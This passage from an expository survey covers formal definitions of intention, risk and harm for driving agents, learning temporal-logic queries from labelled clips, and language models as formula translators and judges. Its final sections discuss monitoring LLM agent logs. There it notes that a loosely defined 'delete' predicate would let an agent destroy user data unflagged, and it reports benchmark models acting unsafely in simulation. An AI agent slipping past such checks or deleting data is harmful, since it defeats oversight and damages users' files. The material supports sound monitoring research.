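The quotient is 0 for an agent that does everything it can to avoid the outcome and 1 for one that does everything it can to cause it. The numerator is the avoidable risk of the whole policy. In "tight", the agent that brakes half the time has P = 0.25, and the minimum and maximum are 0.04 and 0.60, so its quotient is (0.25 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04), or about 0.38. For a whole trajectory, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states with more agency. In their case study, they draw no conclusion if the average agency is below 0.5. Otherwise, they take a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

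In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. Since a car that never moves avoids every collision, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop with no pedestrian within 15 metres. The recorded drive has a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, so the odds of a collision differed very little between the best and worst policies. To get more evidence, the program varies the scene, for example by making the road less slippery, removing the truck or making the pedestrian more cautious. With 21 scenes, the average quotient is 0.84 and the agency reaches 0.50. The method then reports evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian.

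They then compared this agent with two others, stopping once there was enough evidence or after 100 scenes.

| | Scenes | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Agent 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Agent 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The study shows that a concept as hard to define as intention can have a formal test, and that varying the scene can separate agents that look alike in one recording. But the verdicts on agents 1 and 3 depend on the agency threshold, since the program stopped adding scenes almost as soon as the average reached 0.5. The printed definition of a collision also requires the car and pedestrian to be within 5 metres of each other along the road "or" across it, which presumably should be "and", since a car 40 metres away could otherwise count as a collision.

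A more basic problem is that the quotient doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. An agent in "tight" that always keeps its speed has a quotient of 1, because no policy in that model is more likely to crash. The agent's aim may only be to arrive sooner, though. If we add an action that rams the car ahead, P_max becomes 1 and the same agent's quotient falls to 0.56 / 0.96, or about 0.58. The result changes from "evidence of intention" to "undecided" although the agent behaves as before.

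Other definitions address this by considering the agent's reasons for acting. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), an agent roughly intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a similar test by Ward and colleagues, based on whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If a crash were guaranteed, the hurrying agent would still have a reason to keep its speed, but the one that wants a crash would have no reason to ram anybody. Applying the test requires knowing what the agent values. Watching a fixed policy isn't enough, because the policy can't respond to a guarantee it can't observe.

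Intention also involves belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from Duff's legal definition, in which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Many trained agents learn which actions pay off without learning to predict the effects of those actions, so it's unclear whether they have such beliefs. Cano Córdoba and colleagues name the missing beliefs as a limitation and claim only incomplete evidence of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates their quotient for outcomes written as logical formulas, which would suit a search tool, but still leaves beliefs out. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs among the contributions mathematicians could still make.

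Harm is different again, because it requires that something bad happened, which it never does in clip A, and it depends on what caused it. Suppose the agent hits a parked car that the driver behind would otherwise have hit. The parked car gets damaged whatever the agent does, so the avoidable risk of damage is zero, yet the agent caused the damage. The account of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use correctly counts the agent as a cause, because it allows us to hold fixed that the other driver didn't hit the parked car. The car would then have been undamaged if the agent had missed it too.

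### The ambulance

An ambulance carrying a dying patient can speed through a junction or slow down. The probabilities are invented.

| | Speeds through | Slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Patient dies, if there is no crash | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Crash or death | 0.145 | 0.406 |

If the bad event is a crash, speeding has an avoidable risk of 0.04. If it is a crash or the patient's death, speeding is the safest option, and slowing down has an avoidable risk of 0.261. The second calculation treats a crash and a death as equally bad, which may be unfair to the people at the junction.

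Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness keeps the crash as the bad event but allows for the cost of the alternative. For two actions, it is the difference in crash probability multiplied by (N − c) / N, where c is the extra cost of the safer action and a larger N gives costs less weight. If the patient's death has a cost of 100, slowing down has an extra cost of 30. The blame for speeding is then 0.04 × 10/40 = 0.01 with N = 40, and 0.036 with N = 300. N must exceed the highest cost, but its value is otherwise a matter of judgment. When the two actions have equal costs, the formula gives the avoidable risk, calculated from the agent's own beliefs.

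Criminal law broadly treats people as reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. The ambulance's risk may well be justified, so it would be wrong to call its driving reckless, though "risky" seems right. A search tool should therefore report the 0.04 and treat justification as a separate condition, because someone reviewing ambulance drives would want to see the risks before deciding which were justified.

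### The hidden pedestrian

Suppose a parked lorry hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. Given the full state of the simulator, the crash probability is 0.25 if the agent keeps its speed and 0.02 if it slows down, so keeping speed has an avoidable risk of 0.23. But the agent can't see behind the lorry. If only one such scene in a hundred has a pedestrian there, and the others have no crash risk, the probabilities given the agent's information are 0.0025 and 0.0002, and the avoidable risk is 0.0023.

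Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method compares this agent with policies that can use the pedestrian's position, so the agent may look as if it wanted a collision when it drives on because it sees nobody. Varying the scene helps, since an agent that brakes once the truck is gone will get a low quotient in those scenes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge an agent by its own beliefs, but only if those beliefs are reasonable. This condition matters when a dirty camera misses a pedestrian in plain view. The road still looks clear to the agent, but somebody should have cleaned the camera or made the car slow down when its view was poor.

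A developer can compute each clip's avoidable risk twice, once from the information the agent had and once from the full state. If the first value is high, the agent chose badly given what it could see. If only the second is high, the developer should check the sensors first.

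## Learning the query from labelled examples

Somebody had to write down every definition so far, down to the threshold. But a person who can't write a formula for "risky" can usually watch a clip and say whether the driving in it was risky. A program can collect such answers and search for a formula that agrees with them. Each answer is a label. (The labels in a trace list the predicates that are true at one step, whereas these apply to a whole clip.)

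### How one clip removes many formulas

Suppose someone labels clip A of the running example "risky" and clip B "not risky". The program starts from a long list of candidate formulas and keeps those that are true of A and false of B. The formulas that agree with every label so far form the version space. For a list of candidates L and a set of labelled clips S, it is

V = {φ in L : for every clip in S, φ is true of the clip exactly when its label is "risky"}.

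The table shows five candidate queries that fit the labels on clips A and B, and whether each is true of three other clips the program could present for labelling.

| Candidate | Traffic jam, gap always 6 m | Gap shrinks steadily from 100 m to 60 m in four steps | Gap always 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is at some point below 10 m | true | false | false |
| The gap is at some point below 20 m | true | false | false |
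| The gap is below 15 m for two steps in a row | true | false | false |
| The gap at some point halves in one step | false | false | false |
| The gap at some point shrinks by more than 5 m in one step | false | true | false |

Asking about the steady 40-metre gap would probably be a waste of time, because all five candidates are false of it and the expected answer, "not risky", would remove none of them. Asking about the traffic jam is much more useful. "Not risky" removes the first three candidates, and "risky" removes the other two. If the answer is "not risky", asking about the clip with the gap shrinking from 100 metres then removes one of the two that remain.

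The best question splits the version space in half, because either answer then removes half the candidates. With perfect splits, 20 answers would be enough to pick one formula out of a million. But if no formula on the program's list matches what the person means by "risky", the program ends up with a wrong formula or none.

### Filling in the thresholds

*Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) presents Quivr, a program that learns queries about moving objects in video. Another program first tracks the objects and records their positions and speeds. Mell and colleagues wanted to spare people from setting thresholds, which in their experience can take up to an hour per query.

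Quivr's predicates apply to a stretch of a trajectory rather than to one state. A query combines them with "and" or in sequence. For example, "in lane 1, then anything, then in lane 2" finds cars that turn from one lane into the other. The program goes through sketches, which are queries with blanks in place of numbers, and finds which numbers would make each sketch agree with the labels.

The program can rule out many thresholds at once because Mell and colleagues define every numerical predicate so that raising its threshold can only make fewer trajectories match. If a wanted trajectory fails to match at some threshold, it also fails at every higher one, so the program can discard them all. If an unwanted trajectory matches at some threshold, the program can likewise discard that threshold and every lower one.

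One example has two cars and two time steps. The wanted car drives at speed 0.5 and then 0.8, and the unwanted car at 0.9 and then 0.6. The sketch is "speed at least θ₁, then speed at least θ₂". The wanted car matches only if θ₁ is at most 0.5 and θ₂ is at most 0.8. With θ₁ that low, the unwanted car also matches unless θ₂ is above 0.6. The two labels therefore confine θ₂ to between 0.6 and 0.8. Quivr calculates such limits directly, using the same minimum and maximum operations that give the margin of a temporal formula. This made it five times faster than an earlier method that found the limits by binary search.

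Usually many queries still fit the first few labels. Quivr then asks about the trajectory on which the remaining queries are most evenly split.

### What Quivr learned

Mell and colleagues tested Quivr on 17 tasks. Ten involved cars filmed by traffic cameras in Tokyo and Warsaw, six involved laboratory mice, and one involved simulated ships. Quivr started each task with 2 positive and 10 negative examples, then selected 25 more examples to be labelled.

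They scored the learned queries on new trajectories using F1, which combines the share of returned trajectories that are wanted with the share of wanted trajectories that the query returns. A perfect query scores 1, while one that returns every wanted trajectory plus 27 unwanted ones for each scores 0.07. After the 25 extra labels, Quivr scored above 0.9 on all but two tasks. Two neural networks trained on the same number of labels did far worse on most of the tasks.

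The table follows two of the driving tasks, with the extra labels chosen either by Quivr or at random.

| Query to learn | Who chose the clips | No extra labels | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars are close for a long time | Quivr | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| | chance | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A car turns into a lane where another car is driving | Quivr | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
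| | chance | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Of the 17 queries, the one for two close cars is probably the nearest to "risky". It finds cars in parallel lanes that stay within some distance of each other for at least five seconds, and Quivr has to learn that distance. Ten well-chosen labels raised the score from 0.07 to 0.92, while 25 random ones barely changed it. Most pairs of cars are far apart, so a random clip usually resembles the 40-metre gap in the first table. Even with the distance learned, the query would still match cars in a traffic jam.

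On the turning task, Quivr's score fell as it received more labels, and random clips worked better. Mell and colleagues limited the search to queries with at most three predicates, which can only be part of the explanation. The correct query has four, but so does the query for two close cars, and evidently some shorter query picks out the same cars in that footage. A developer can't tell in advance whether a shorter substitute exists. The developer can't detect the failure from the labels either, because the queries that scored 0.18 on new clips agreed with every label Quivr had received.

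In 16 of the 17 tasks, a query rather than a person produced the labels. Mell and colleagues wrote the queries for the ten driving tasks themselves, and for the mouse tasks they implemented behaviours described in the dataset. So the labels never contradicted each other, and a formula that fit them all was certain to exist. Neither is guaranteed when people label clips as "risky".

### Inventing the next question

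Quivr can only ask about trajectories it already has. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that generates its own. The program learns LTLf formulas and keeps one formula from the version space as its current hypothesis. It then picks a second formula and looks for a distinguishing trace, meaning a sequence of events on which the two formulas disagree. The person's answer always removes at least one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the second one without asking anything.

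In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them, and the user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. At one point the program's hypothesis only requires a delivery at some later step. The rival formula, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), is correct. The hypothesis allows the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", but the rival does not. The user rejects this trace, so the rival becomes the new hypothesis.

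The user can also give hints in plain language. The program first asks what kind of thing is wrong, for example whether a required event is missing, and then which event it is and when it should happen. The hint "A delivery should follow every pickup" becomes a formula that every acceptable trace must satisfy. With this hint, the program needed 16 labels instead of 20 to find the robot's rule.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for the 20 targets where any sequence of events was allowed, and 2.5 for the other 16, where it could only choose traces that were possible in a simulated environment. It found all 36 targets, provided it compared its hypothesis with every remaining candidate formula. Correct hints reduced the total number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them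 only to decide which candidates to try first, but when it used them to exclude formulas, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs.

A simulated teacher answered every question by checking the trace against the target formula, so its answers were always definite and correct. The program also had a rough figure for the target's length. Roy and Huang leave human users and inconsistent labels to future work. For a driving agent, someone would also have to turn each invented trace into a clip, which is possible only if real cars could move that way.

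Their results also suggest that random drives would be a poor test of a learned formula. When the program compared only three rival formulas at a time, as a shortcut, it often stopped at a wrong one. This happened in 135 runs in the simulated environments. Sixty random test traces exposed the error in 3 of those runs, and 300 exposed it in 21. The other wrong formulas differed from the right ones only in situations that random behaviour hardly ever reached. A formula for "risky" could similarly agree with a person on thousands of ordinary drives and be wrong in the rare situation that matters.

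### Labelling states and policies

Labels on clips can't capture a risk that the clips don't show. A viewer has to give two identical clips the same label, even if the agent in one always brakes at 6 metres and the agent in the other only sometimes does. To learn a formula about probabilities, a program needs labels on something other than clips.

In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, the expert labels a state as dangerous if the probability of trouble within a given number of steps is at or above a given threshold. The program has a model of the environment and learns a PCTL formula that is true of the safe states and false of the dangerous ones. In a simulated warehouse, containers of water must not touch containers of rubidium, which explodes in water. The program needed as few as four safe examples to recover the rule that a separator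 must stand between the two kinds of container.

The method failed when the rule was that a state is safe if two rubidium containers touch or two water containers touch. The program's language had no "or", so it looked for what the safe examples had in common. In one run, it found only that some object stood on another. With eight safe examples and four or more dangerous ones, it found no formula. "Risky" driving may well have this form, since following too closely and cutting in are both risky but have little in common except that another car is nearby. The method also leaves the expert to choose the horizon and the threshold, which are two of the hardest choices in defining "risky".

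*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns the threshold as well. Its examples are whole policies, each paired with a model of its surroundings and labelled good or bad. For each temporal formula, a model checker computes the probability that each policy satisfies it. If the lowest probability among the good policies is clearly above the highest among the bad ones, the program sets the threshold halfway between them.

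They tested this on agents crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. Ten policies had learned to reach a campsite and avoid the holes, and ten had learned only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, the program returned P>0.76[G¬hole], meaning that the agent has more than a 76% chance of never falling in. The 0.76 depends on the sample, so a different set of bad policies would change the threshold even if people's views of what is safe stayed the same. In these experiments, "clearly above" meant a difference of more than 0.05. That is too coarse for driving, where an agent that crashes on one drive in 100 is far worse than one that crashes on one in 10,000.

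The learned formula can also separate the examples without describing the task. For agents that had to visit campsite a and then campsite b, the program found that good policies were likely to visit a and likely to visit b, but it left out the order. Somebody also still has to label the policies, and labelling them for risk requires knowing how often each agent crashes, which they can't learn from watching a few clips.

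### Grouping the clips first

A program can also look for kinds of behaviour without any labels. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) recorded 1,000 battles each from a hand-written expert agent and a trained one in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their program grouped each agent's battles by similar patterns of action. For each group, it then searched for temporal formulas that were true much more often in that group than in the battles of an agent acting at random. Because agents rarely do anything without exception, the formulas could replace "always" with a weaker condition, such as "at least 80% of the time".

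After watching the replays, Sequeira and colleagues described one of the expert's groups as "cautious". Its units stayed where they were, or captured one building and then stopped. The formulas for this group linked doing nothing to conditions such as defenders around the enemy's command centre. So the program found the group and described what the agent did, and people supplied the word "cautious".

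A developer could try the same with driving clips and look for a "risky" group, but nothing makes the program sort by risk. Several of the StarCraft groups reflected the map as much as the strategy, for example whether the way to the command centre was blocked. The program might just as easily sort driving clips into "heavy traffic" and "open road".

### What the labels for "risky" would be like

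People may judge a clip by how it ended. If both positive examples end in a crash and the ten negative ones don't, F crash agrees with all twelve labels. It is also very short, and Roy and Huang's program starts with the shortest formula that fits. Further questions won't correct this if the person keeps judging by outcome, because they will label clip A "not risky". One remedy is to stop each clip early. A viewer who sees clip A only up to step 4, when the gap is 6 metres and closing, doesn't know that the car will avoid a crash.

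A missing predicate can instead empty the version space. If the program has only the predicates lane-1, behind and crash, clips A and B have the same trace but opposite labels, so no candidate query remains after two answers. This failure is useful because it shows the developer that something is missing, such as a predicate for distance.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem, because a single one can permanently remove the right formula. If a person gives the wrong label 5% of the time, the chance that all 37 labels in a Quivr task are right is 0.95³⁷, or about 15%. The real chance may be lower, because the program selects clips that the candidate formulas classify differently, and many of these will be borderline.

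Several methods therefore accept a formula that is wrong about some of the examples. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) lets the user limit the errors, and notes that fitting every noisy label often produces a formula too complicated to read. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, describe this approach as seeking agreement with most but not all examples. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) asks for a formula that is true of almost all positive examples and almost no negative ones. Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, apply signal temporal logic to small, noisy sets of recordings that experts have labelled good or bad. Their cases are ship surveillance and breathing problems. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes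 (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, deal with faults in the recording instead. For each recorded trace, they require the formula to fit at least one of the traces that differ from it in a few places.

However, a program that tolerates errors can prevent the developer from learning that a predicate is missing. Given clips A and B but no distance predicate, it can treat one of the two labels as a mistake.

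It also misrepresents people who disagree. Viewers differ in how dangerous they find the same scene, and much of this difference isn't due to carelessness. Suppose six people in ten always label steady close following as risky and the other four never do. A program that pools their labels will adopt the majority's formula and count the four as wrong every time, although each of them is consistent.

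It would be better to learn a separate formula for each person. If one person's labels lead to "the gap is at some point below 10 metres" and another's to "the gap at some point halves in one step", Roy and Huang's method for comparing rival formulas can search for a case where they disagree, such as the traffic jam. The two people can then discuss whether a traffic jam is risky, which is easier than agreeing on a definition.

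## Asking in plain words: language models as translators and judges

Labelling clips takes time, and most people would rather type "show me risky overtaking". A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write prose and answer questions, can handle this request in two ways. As a translator, it turns the request into a formula, which an ordinary search program runs on the recordings. As a judge, it takes each recording as text or video and outputs whether it fits the request.

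### Clip A, translated and judged

Clip A of the running example shows no overtaking, so suppose the request is "show me risky driving". A translator might return F(ttc < 2), where ttc is the time to collision in steps. Clip A matches because at step 3 the gap is 12 metres and has just shrunk by 10, which leaves 1.2 steps. Clip B doesn't match because its time to collision never comes near two steps. A judge might call clip A risky because the car "closes in fast and comes within six metres", and clip B safe. These invented answers agree about the clips, but the user can learn more about the definition of "risky" from the formula because it states the threshold.

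| Choice | Translator's formula | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad event | hitting the car ahead, though only the code for ttc shows this | not stated |
| Horizon | two steps | not stated |
| Threshold | no probability, because ttc assumes that both cars keep their present speeds | not stated, and six metres may not be the real reason |

The model supplied the 2, which wasn't in the request. Anyone who can read the formula can change the 2 to a 3, but a user who skips the formula won't notice that the model chose a number. A translator would also have accepted the vague requests in ASQ-IT's pilot studies, picking a number of seconds for "takes time before jumping", for example.

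Finding the judge's threshold takes an experiment. A developer could edit clip A so that the smallest gap is 8 metres, then 10, then 12, and see where the verdict changes. The developer could also write the threshold and time horizon into the instructions, for example "call a clip risky if a crash within two steps had at least a 20% chance". But nobody can determine that chance just by looking at five frames, so the judge's estimates would need the same calibration check as any other crash predictor's.

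### From a sentence to a formula

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) breaks translation into steps. An example of a request to translate is "the car gets close to the one in front and later moves to lane 4".

1. Lifting finds the phrases that stand for predicates and replaces them with placeholders, which leaves "prop1 and later prop2".
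2. Translation turns this into F(prop1 ∧ F prop2).
3. Grounding connects each placeholder to something a program can check, here gap < 10 and lane-4.

For the request "show me risky overtaking", lifting finds a single phrase and translation gives F prop1. This translation is perfect, but it leaves the whole definition of risk to grounding, which English and colleagues say most earlier tests ignored.

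The newest scores are high when the possible requests are limited. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading commercial models with a translator small enough to run on a robot. The small translator answers questions such as whether the robot must avoid a place, and which one, and a fixed program assembles the answers into a formula. For more deeply nested formulas, the translator picks one symbol at a time from a list. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

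| Requests | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas unlike those in the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The rover's commands combine at most three patterns, of eleven possible kinds, and the 36 predicates are fixed in advance. ASQ-IT's menus are similarly restricted, so a model that filled them in from free text would probably do well on any request the menus cover, but it would be no use for other requests. Schön and colleagues write a translator's accuracy as the chance that it can express the intended formula multiplied by the chance that it then picks the right one. If the menus have no predicate for distance, the first factor is zero for "gets too close". A translator that always produces a valid formula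 will then produce one for something else, so it should be able to refuse.

Accuracy falls as formulas grow. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas with up to 80 symbols, put them into English using fixed grammatical rules, and had three language models reword the sentences. Each formula is paired with its original sentence and three rewordings, making 5,900 pairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right when the prompt included a few examples. Few people searching for clips would ask for anything so complicated. Some failures came from errors in the English. Bayat and colleagues checked the rewordings that every model had failed on and corrected the faulty ones, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Because they checked only failures, the corrections could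 hardly have lowered the scores.

The same model's score fell to 48% when coloured regions on a robot's map replaced the abstract placeholders. English and colleagues found a similar drop with older and smaller models. In their tests, one system translated lifted sentences almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 46% to 60% when it also had to find and ground the predicates. Their grounding test included phrases such as "glass for alcoholic beverage", which the model had to match to the predicate for a wine glass.

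The true figure may be even lower. In the warehouse scenario, the best grounding method got all of a sentence's predicates right only 13% of the time, so the share of fully correct formulas can't have been as high as 46%. The reported accuracies are almost identical to another measure in the paper, the share of formulas that accept one good example trace and reject one bad one. A formula with a wrong predicate can still pass that test.

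*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) used 15 requirements from real software documents and had models define the predicates too. Six models got between 63% and 83% right on the first attempt, and badly defined predicates were among the most common faults. GPT 5.2 had the best score, but two of its formulas for the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time. Some of the differing formulas were equivalent, but two people who type the same request into a search tool that relies on such a model could still get different clips.

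The hardest of the 15 requirements, though it looked easy, allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of attempts to translate it were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did. A driving rule such as "the agent may overtake except at a junction" could easily be mistranslated in the same way. The resulting formula would be true of every clip in which the agent overtakes at a junction, so a search for violations would miss the clips the user wanted.

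### Whether the user can check the formula

The main advantage of a translator is that people can inspect its output, but they aren't very good at it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) describes a study prompted by a colloquium speaker who made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. The audience didn't notice, though some of them knew the logic. The study tested students and researchers. When participants translated formulas into English, 15% to 24% of the answers were wrong, depending on the group. When they wrote formulas from English, 28% to 47% were wrong. The researchers did best in both directions.

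The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose a user wants clips in which the agent brakes whenever it is close to the car ahead. The correct formula is G(close → brakes), where G means "always". Without the G, close → brakes applies only to the first frame. Clip A begins with a gap of 30 metres, so the agent isn't close to the car ahead and the formula is true whatever the agent does later. A reader who mentally adds the missing "always" would approve the incorrect formula.

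People also misread "until". About half of one class took "φ until ψ" to be true even if ψ never happens, which is wrong under the standard definition. This misreading weakens a popular safeguard, in which the user confirms an English translation of the model's formula. Bayat and colleagues' program produces that translation with the same fixed rules, which turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds", so a user who misunderstands "until" will misread the English too. Translating it as "ψ must happen at some point, and φ holds at every step before that" would be clumsier but safer.

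*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether putting formulas into English helps people judge them. The study showed 62 people a simulated game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, and asked whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win the game. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to approve specifications, including bad ones, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Replacing the symbols with indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. The task was harder than reading a formula, because participants also had to imagine all the plans it allowed, but a user checking a query likewise has to imagine the clips it would return.

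Showing the clips themselves may work better. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates sections of a driving code, 273 words long on average, into LTLf. Comparing texts that long with their formulas took the team too much time, so they had a program generate a short trace that violates each formula, and two team members judged whether the trace also broke the rule as written. One trace can expose an error but can't show that the rest of the formula is right. A search tool could do the same with real clips, showing one that barely matches and one that barely fails. If the translator is unsure between two formulas, the traces that Roy and Huang use to separate rival candidates would show the user where the formulas differ.

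A correct translation may still not give the user what they need, because the request itself may need revising. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) therefore treats the translator's accuracy and the match with the user's intent as separate goals. For example, a user might ask for "gaps below 10 metres", get only traffic jams from a correct translation, and realise that the request was wrong.

### Searching driving logs by description

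Developers of self-driving cars have far more footage than they can watch. *RefAV* (2025) introduced 10,000 plain-language requests for finding scenes in driving footage, such as a vehicle turning left across the recording car's path in the rain. According to *SMc2f* (2026), the accompanying challenge covers 1,000 short drives. For each request, a system must identify when the scene starts and ends in a drive and which road users take part. Many scenes don't occur in a given drive, so the system must also be able to return nothing.

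In RefAV, a language model writes a short Python program instead of a temporal formula. The program combines ready-made functions that each find a simple event or relation. For "risky overtaking", it might look for a car that starts behind another, changes lane, gets ahead and moves back with less than 10 metres to spare. A programmer can read the program line by line, and it can include arithmetic that plain LTLf can't express. But the 10-metre threshold would again come from the language model.

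*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) lists further difficulties. Requests for "passing" and "overtaking" may require different conditions. The recorded paths of other cars come from imperfect sensors, so a car may briefly disappear or receive a new identity number halfway through. This is a serious problem for overtaking, because the program must establish that the car now behind is the same one that was ahead.

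AutoMine runs each program on real drives, summarises the results and uses the summary to repair the program. This should catch a program that returns every car or none. It is less likely to catch a threshold of 10 metres where the user meant 20, because both produce believable results. Some requests concern things that the cars' paths don't show, so AutoMine also adds functions that use a vision model to answer questions about the camera images.

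### Judging the logs of language-model agents

Language models also act as agents. Someone might ask one to free up space on a computer, and it would list the folders, read some files and delete others. The trajectory is then a log of messages, commands (called tool calls) and their results. The log has no equivalent of the gap in metres, so an easy alternative is to give the whole log to another model and ask whether the agent behaved safely.

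Many tests of agents already use language models as judges. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares seven earlier safety benchmarks, five of which rely at least partly on a model's judgement. R-Judge is the only one in which a model judges whole trajectories using a description of safety in ordinary language. Zhan and colleagues consider such judges useful for a first screening but don't trust them further, because nobody has defined exactly what their verdicts mean.

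One can still measure whether a judge agrees with people, though simple percentages mislead. Suppose people call 5 logs in 100 reckless. A judge that calls every log safe agrees with them 95% of the time and is useless. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A judge that always answers "safe" would also be expected to agree 95% of the time by chance, so its kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

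People must also agree before their verdicts can serve as a standard. In *Little Tricky Logic*, two researchers sorted wrong formulas by type of error and agreed with a kappa of 0.91, but only after eight rounds of sorting and discussion and 18 significant revisions to their written definitions. The label "reckless" is surely no easier to apply than "left out an 'always'", so a developer who collects one quick opinion per log is unlikely to get much agreement, from people or models.

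When unsafe behaviour is rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false. Suppose 1 log in 100 is unsafe, and a judge catches 90% of the unsafe logs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 logs, it flags 90 unsafe ones and 495 safe ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. This may be acceptable for a search tool, since reading 585 logs is much easier than reading 10,000. But the share of logs flagged would be a poor estimate of how often the agent misbehaves, because it is nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%.

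### No deletion before a backup

Some rules for these agents don't need a judge. "No deletion before a backup" concerns the order of two kinds of tool call, so temporal logic suits it well. The obvious formula, ¬delete U backup, requires a backup to happen eventually, so an agent that only reads files violates it. Many of Greenman and colleagues' students overlooked this requirement. The formula (¬delete U backup) ∨ G¬delete fixes the problem by also allowing agents that never delete anything.

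The improved rule still allows an agent to back up a file, edit it and then delete it, even though no copy of the edited version exists. A stricter rule applies the same condition again after every edit. If R is the improved formula, the stricter one is R ∧ G(edit → R).

| Log | ¬delete U backup | Improved rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup, delete | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| delete, backup | breaks | breaks | breaks |
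| read, read | breaks | obeys | obeys |
| backup, edit, delete | obeys | obeys | breaks |

The predicates need as much care as the formula. "Backup" should be true only if the copy succeeded and includes the files that the agent later deletes. "Delete" should cover the delete command, overwriting a file, and running a script that removes it. Otherwise, an agent could destroy the user's data without breaking the rule.

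### Checking plans and policies

SENTINEL uses temporal rules to test language models that control simulated household robots. One rule is that if the stove is on, the robot must eventually turn it off. Zhan and colleagues test each model in three ways. First, the model translates safety rules into formulas. Second, it writes a plan, which a program checks against the correct formulas. Third, the robot acts in the simulator, and the program combines several runs into a tree.

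The rules for trees use computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic without probabilities. In CTL, AG φ means that φ holds at every step of every branch, and EF φ means that some branch reaches a state where φ holds. The tree contains only branches from the sampled runs, so "on every branch" means "in every sampled run". As with an empty search result, 20 independent runs without a violation only put an upper bound on its probability, here about 14%. Zhan and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee. They chose it because a probabilistic model checker would need a workable model of a language model's output probabilities, which nobody has. Counting the sampled runs that break a rule could still give a rough estimate of risk, but CTL doesn't use that count, so a rule broken in one run out of twenty gets the same verdict as a rule broken in all of them.

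| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules translated correctly | 71.4% | 76.4% | 84.5% |
| Plans that obey the rules | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.5% |
| Simulated tasks carried out safely | 67.3% | 55.0% | 34.9% |

Zhan and colleagues use translation as a proxy for whether a model understands the rules. If they are right, understanding the rules isn't enough to make a model act safely, because the model that translated best acted least safely of the three. The last row uses a different set of tasks from the first two, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop between rows, but not why the order of the models reverses. Some hazards appear only in the last test. For example, a plan to put down a phone may look harmless until the simulator places the phone next to water.

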